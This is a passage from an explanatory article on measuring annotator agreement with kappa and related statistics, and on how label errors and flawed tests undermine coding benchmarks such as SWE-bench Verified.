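Fleiss' kappa differs from Cohen's even with two annotators, because it calculates Pe from their pooled label frequencies instead of each annotator's own. It would have suited the app reviews better, since each was labelled by two of four possible annotators rather than a fixed pair, but the values are almost identical, at 0.494 for Fleiss' and 0.495 for Cohen's. Gwet shows in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the variance formula for Fleiss' kappa in widely used software is not valid for constructing confidence intervals.

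Fleiss' kappa also requires complete data, which can force researchers to discard many responses. Herrmann and colleagues studied how developers perceive the tone of 100 written statements. Of their 180 responses, they excluded 17 from people outside their target group and had to drop another 118 from people who hadn't labelled every statement, which left 45. Krippendorff's alpha can use incomplete responses. It equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers often require an alpha of at least 0.8.

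Failed programs often contain more than one error, so the last row of the table matters most for contest code. Nogueira and colleagues used kappa only for runtime errors, where each program had a single label. For compilation errors, where a program could have several, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that both annotators chose by the number that either chose. If one annotator chooses "missing import" and "undeclared variable" and the other chooses only "missing import", the index is 1/2. The average index was about 0.8, but the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance, so this doesn't show that the annotators agreed more on compilation errors than on runtime errors.

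Wei et al. and the HumanEval+ study also allowed several labels per program, but both report an ordinary Cohen's kappa without explaining how they calculated it, so readers can't tell whether two annotators who shared one label out of two counted as agreeing, disagreeing or partly agreeing.

### Misnamed and misused measures

*Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering* (Díaz, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 49 studies in which several researchers had labelled material such as interviews and then calculated how consistent their labels were. In 33 of these studies, the researchers said they had measured reliability, but most had measured agreement.

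Díaz and colleagues define agreement as giving an item the same value, and reliability as distinguishing between items consistently. If one reviewer always scores code exactly one point higher than another, their scores are perfectly reliable in this sense, yet they never agree. A correlation would show this consistency, but Cohen's kappa would not. The distinction is useful, but usage varies, and Landis and Koch describe kappa as a possible measure of reliability. Calling a coefficient a measure of "reliability" therefore does little harm if the paper names the coefficient correctly.

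Missing information is a more serious problem. Only 8 of the 49 studies stated which part of the data both annotators had labelled, and only 5 gave a minimum acceptable value. Three reported a "kappa" without saying which kind. Almost none described the labelling process in enough detail, including how the researchers had divided the material into items. Without the number and type of items, a reader can't calculate a confidence interval or tell whether a value of 0.86 comes from 15 programs or 1,500.

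Some authors also confuse the coefficients with percent agreement. One study in the review reported "75% agreement" and called it substantial using Landis and Koch's bands, which apply to kappa. Another interpreted a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 as 69 percent agreement. This confusion can badly mislead readers, because 85 percent agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.70 in the balanced example above and 0.13 in the skewed one.

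*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed about all 14 models, and attributes it to the paradox, but the formula can't give that result. With perfect agreement, kappa is 1 if the raters used more than one label. If they used only one, Po and Pe are both 1, and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. Kappa is exactly 0 when one annotator gives every item the same label and the other doesn't. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report such a case, with 85.7 percent agreement on 14 social media posts. They print the number of items, percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side, so readers can see that the zero comes from a tiny sample with almost no variety in its labels.

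## Does high agreement show that the labels are right?

No, high agreement shows that labels are reliable (consistent). It is good evidence that they are also valid (correct) only if the annotators are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

*Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from education research. If annotators define "student engagement" as raising a hand, they can agree almost perfectly and still miss every student who is quietly paying attention.

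### From agreement to accuracy

If annotators make mistakes independently, kappa shows how accurate they are. Suppose half of a set of failed programs have algorithm errors and half have implementation errors. Two annotators each choose the right label with probability a, whichever kind of error the program has. They agree when both are right, with probability a², and when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)², because with only two labels two wrong answers must match. Each annotator uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5, and

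κ = (a² + (1 − a)² − 0.5) / 0.5 = (2a − 1)².

Two annotators who are each 90 percent accurate agree on 82 percent of the programs and have a kappa of 0.64. If both are 95 percent accurate, kappa is 0.81. If their accuracies differ, kappa is (2a − 1)(2b − 1), where a and b are the two accuracies, so a kappa of 0.64 could also come from one perfect annotator and one who is right 82 percent of the time.

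Suppose two annotators both attribute every timeout to an implementation error. Of 100 failed programs, 20 timed out because their algorithm was too slow, so both annotators mislabel all 20. If they label the rest correctly, kappa is 1 and accuracy is 80 percent. A shared rule that mislabeled more programs would lower accuracy further and leave kappa at 1.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If r is the correlation between the two annotators' errors, the formula for balanced labels becomes

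κ = (2a − 1)² + 4ra(1 − a).

If two annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their kappa is 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68. This is higher than the 0.64 for two annotators who are each right 90 percent of the time and make errors independently.

### Where shared errors come from

Annotators often make the same errors because they had the same training. A trainer who corrects their practice labels makes them more consistent, but also passes on any misunderstanding the trainer has. Researchers who label data for their own study have even more in common, including a view of what the categories mean and perhaps a hope for a particular result.

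Agreement is also less informative if the annotators wrote their codebook, which defines the labels, while discussing the same items. They may then remember what they decided about an item instead of applying the definition. Testing the codebook on new items, as Wei and colleagues did, avoids this.

Some researchers measure agreement only after the annotators have discussed their differences. Thomas and colleagues criticise papers that report annotators talking until kappa reached 0.80 but don't explain how they settled their disputes. The final kappa is the same whether the discussion corrected real mistakes or the more confident annotator prevailed.

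Suggestions from an AI model can have a similar effect. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that people label less accurately after seeing a wrong suggestion from a model. Two annotators who see the same wrong suggestion may then make the same error.

### What wrong labels do to a tool's score

Suppose a tool sorts failed programs into the same two categories with 95 percent accuracy, and researchers score it against labels that are 90 percent accurate. If the errors are independent, the tool matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

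0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

A tool that is really 85 percent accurate would score 78 percent. The gap between the two tools shrinks from 10 points to 8, and detecting it takes roughly 56 percent more test items (1/0.8²). A perfect tool would score only 90 percent. The ranking is still right, though, and someone who knows how accurate the labels are can calculate the true scores.

Shared errors are worse because they can reverse the ranking of tools. In the example with 20 mislabelled programs, a tool that had learned the annotators' mistaken rule would score 100 percent, and a tool that was always right would score 80 percent. This could easily happen if the first tool's developers trained it on labels from the same annotators.

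### SWE-bench Verified: approved by three annotators

SWE-bench Verified, a set of GitHub issues that many developers used to compare coding models, is a good case for studying how much error can survive careful annotation. A model reads an issue from one of 12 Python projects and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. The annotators' job was to remove unfair tasks.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks. To qualify, the developers had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled, and they received detailed feedback. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 from any of them, which eliminated 68.3 percent of the tasks. It chose the final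 500 from the rest, so every task in the benchmark had the approval of all three developers who rated it.

Brand and Denain (June 2025) estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's tasks were still flawed. Their main reason for confidence was the use of three independent annotators. They also inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid.

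OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks, or 59.4 percent of those audited. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because of how the tasks were chosen. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 percent of the benchmark, and this is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

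In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't describe. In one of these, the original change fixed three bugs and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

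These flaws favour models that remember the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called edit_only that the issue didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. If passing the 82 flawed tasks required such knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6 percent. The best reported score was already 80.9 percent.

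Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks results on the benchmark, now marks it as "Flawed" but still repeats the 5 to 10 percent estimate.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter first selected 286 suspicious tasks. Five engineers reviewed each one and found 249 broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. The engineers formed their judgments before seeing the AI analysis, which limits copying. But neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so both counts leave out any broken tasks the filter missed.

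The best model had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes.

### Did the annotators miss the same flaws?

Three careful annotators could all overlook a flaw by chance. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which introduces an AI tool called ExLabel for finding flawed tasks, contains the figures needed to check whether chance is enough to explain the result. The paper starts with OpenAI's labels for all 1,699 tasks and keeps only those on which the three annotators agreed. They agreed about whether the tests were fair in 981 tasks and disagreed in the other 718. The published counts imply that all three rejected the tests in 321 of the 981 tasks and approved them in 660.

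If every rejected task really was unfair and each annotator had the same independent chance of noticing a flaw, the counts fit a chance of about 67 percent. All three annotators would then notice 30 percent of the flaws (0.67³), and all three would miss 3.6 percent (0.33³). About 39 of the 660 approved tasks, or 6 percent, would therefore have a flaw that no annotator noticed.

OpenAI's audit found unfair tests in at least 15 percent of the final benchmark. The annotators therefore seem to have missed the same flaws more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Some flaws may be hard for anyone to notice until a correct solution fails. The auditors may also have been stricter than the original annotators, which would account for part of the difference.

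Two of the ExLabel researchers reviewed the unanimous labels and removed 148 of the 660 approvals (22 percent), mainly because the tests required an exact error message that the issue didn't give. In one task, a program that reported the right error in different words would fail the tests. Some annotators may have noticed the problem and considered it minor, since the researchers counted ratings of both 0 and 1 as approval.

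### Keeping only the items on which everyone agrees

The two researchers report a kappa of 0.928 for their decisions about which labels to remove, and they cite it in their threats-to-validity section as protection against annotation errors. The kappa measures how consistently they applied their cleaning rules, not how well OpenAI's annotators agreed or whether the remaining labels are correct.

They also measured agreement on tasks that were probably easier than average. Suppose half of a dataset is easy, with annotators 98 percent accurate, and half is hard, with annotators 70 percent accurate. If the two labels are equally common and errors are independent, two annotators would have a kappa of 0.54 on the whole dataset. Keeping only the items on which three earlier annotators agreed would leave about two-thirds of the dataset and reduce the share of hard items from 50 to 28 percent. Two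 new annotators with the same skill would have a kappa of 0.71 on the remaining items.

Selecting unanimous items is a reasonable way to get cleaner labels. In this example, the unanimous label is right for 98 percent of the remaining items, compared with 84 percent for a single annotator's labels on the full set. The improvement depends on annotators making independent errors, however, and the 148 removed approvals are a reason not to assume that they do.

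The selection also limits how well the test results apply to new datasets. ExLabel's F1 for finding unfair tests in Python tasks was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the underlying model. The researchers excluded from this measurement the 718 tasks on which the annotators disagreed, and any on which they themselves couldn't agree. Someone screening a new dataset would have to judge such tasks too, and ExLabel would probably do worse on them.

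### Checking labels against other evidence

*On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018), a study of automatic bug fixing, compared developers' labels with two other sources. In the study, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, or code changes, from eight tools that predate today's language models. For each patch, five developers judged whether it was equivalent to the original programmer's fix, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

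The developers agreed fully on 82 percent of the patches when "I don't know" answers are excluded, but all five gave the same answer on only 62.4 percent. The average kappa between pairs of developers was 0.691.

Two test-generation programs produced new tests that exposed 51 faulty patches, all of which the majority of developers had rejected. This is better evidence of validity than the kappa because the tests don't depend on how the developers think. The evidence is one-sided, though, because the tests missed about two-thirds of the 152 patches that the majority had rejected.

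The researchers who built the repair tools had also labelled the patches, and their labels matched the developers' majority label for 88.8 percent of them. Despite this high agreement, the tool builders tended to be lenient. The developers rejected ten of the 43 patches (23 percent) that the tool builders had called correct, but accepted only two that the tool builders had called incorrect. The patches came from rival tools as well as the builders' own, so the leniency wasn't necessarily self-serving.

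In this study, selecting only unanimous items made little difference to agreement. The tool builders' labels matched 89.0 percent of the labels on which all five developers agreed, almost the same share as for the majority labels. Such selection can raise agreement, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

Le and colleagues also asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority to look at a patch again, without telling them they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer, so many of the disagreements were probably slips. But the researchers didn't ask anyone in the majority to look again, so the exercise could only increase agreement.

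### AI models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use a language model to label data and check a sample of its labels against a person's. Hadhoud and colleagues did this with editorials, which are written explanations of how to solve a contest problem. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote editorials for 11 problems. An expert with an olympiad medal, who didn't know which model had written each editorial, judged 15 of the 22 correct. Gemini 3 Pro then judged the same editorials, using the official solution as a reference.

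Gemini agreed with the expert on 18 of the 22 editorials (kappa 0.611). The approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 0.96, so the agreement could be anything from poor to excellent. The figures imply that Gemini rejected three editorials that the expert had approved and approved one that the expert had rejected. The two agreed on the severity of errors in only three of seven cases (kappa 0.152), and Hadhoud and colleagues treat the severity labels as exploratory.

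With a single expert, agreement can't show who was right when the two differed. Contest problems offer a way to check, because the models also wrote programs based on their editorials. Twelve of the 15 editorials that the expert called correct led to an accepted program, and none of the seven that the expert called incorrect did. For such a small sample, this strongly supports the expert's labels. Of the other three programs, two were too slow and one crashed. The fault could lie in the program or in an editorial that the expert judged too generously.

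Thomas and colleagues warn of circular validation, in which one AI model checks another that has the same weaknesses. An online judge's verdict avoids this problem because it comes from running the program. They also describe a stricter test for replacing human annotators, which compares the model with at least three people on 50 to 100 examples. The model passes if it agrees with the group about as well as an individual person does.

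ExLabel also tests its labels by using them to select training data. After the tool filtered 5,000 programming tasks, a small model trained on successful solutions to the remaining tasks solved 66.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.4 percent after training on the unfiltered data. The gain suggests that the labels are useful, although SWE-bench Verified has many of the flaws that ExLabel is meant to find.

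### What a paper should report

A paper should publish a confidence interval for kappa and the full agreement table, which shows which categories the annotators confused. It should report whether the researchers measured agreement before or after the annotators discussed the items, and before or after anyone removed difficult ones. Thomas and colleagues add that readers need to know the annotators' expertise and how the team developed the codebook and settled disputes. If a third person made the final decision, the paper should report whether that person knew who had chosen which label.

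A small table and a few sentences would be enough to report all this for the two annotators who agreed on 85 of 100 failed programs. Besides the kappa of 0.70 and its interval, the paper might report that the annotators worked separately, that they hadn't written the categories, and that a third programmer settled the 15 disagreements after seeing both labels but not who had assigned them.

Benchmarks need similar records. Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. It would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and, if a cleaner subset of tasks exists, a second score on that subset.

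Evaluators can check labels against evidence that doesn't depend on the same annotators or tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would not have merged many of them. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

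The online judge can be used to check the labels on failed contest programs. A programmer takes 30 programs labelled "implementation error", repairs the code without changing the algorithm, and submits them. If the judge accepts a repaired program, its algorithm was probably sound and the label right. If it accepts all 30, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of correct "implementation error" labels is 88 to 100 percent. A rejection is harder to interpret, because the label may be wrong or the repair may have failed.
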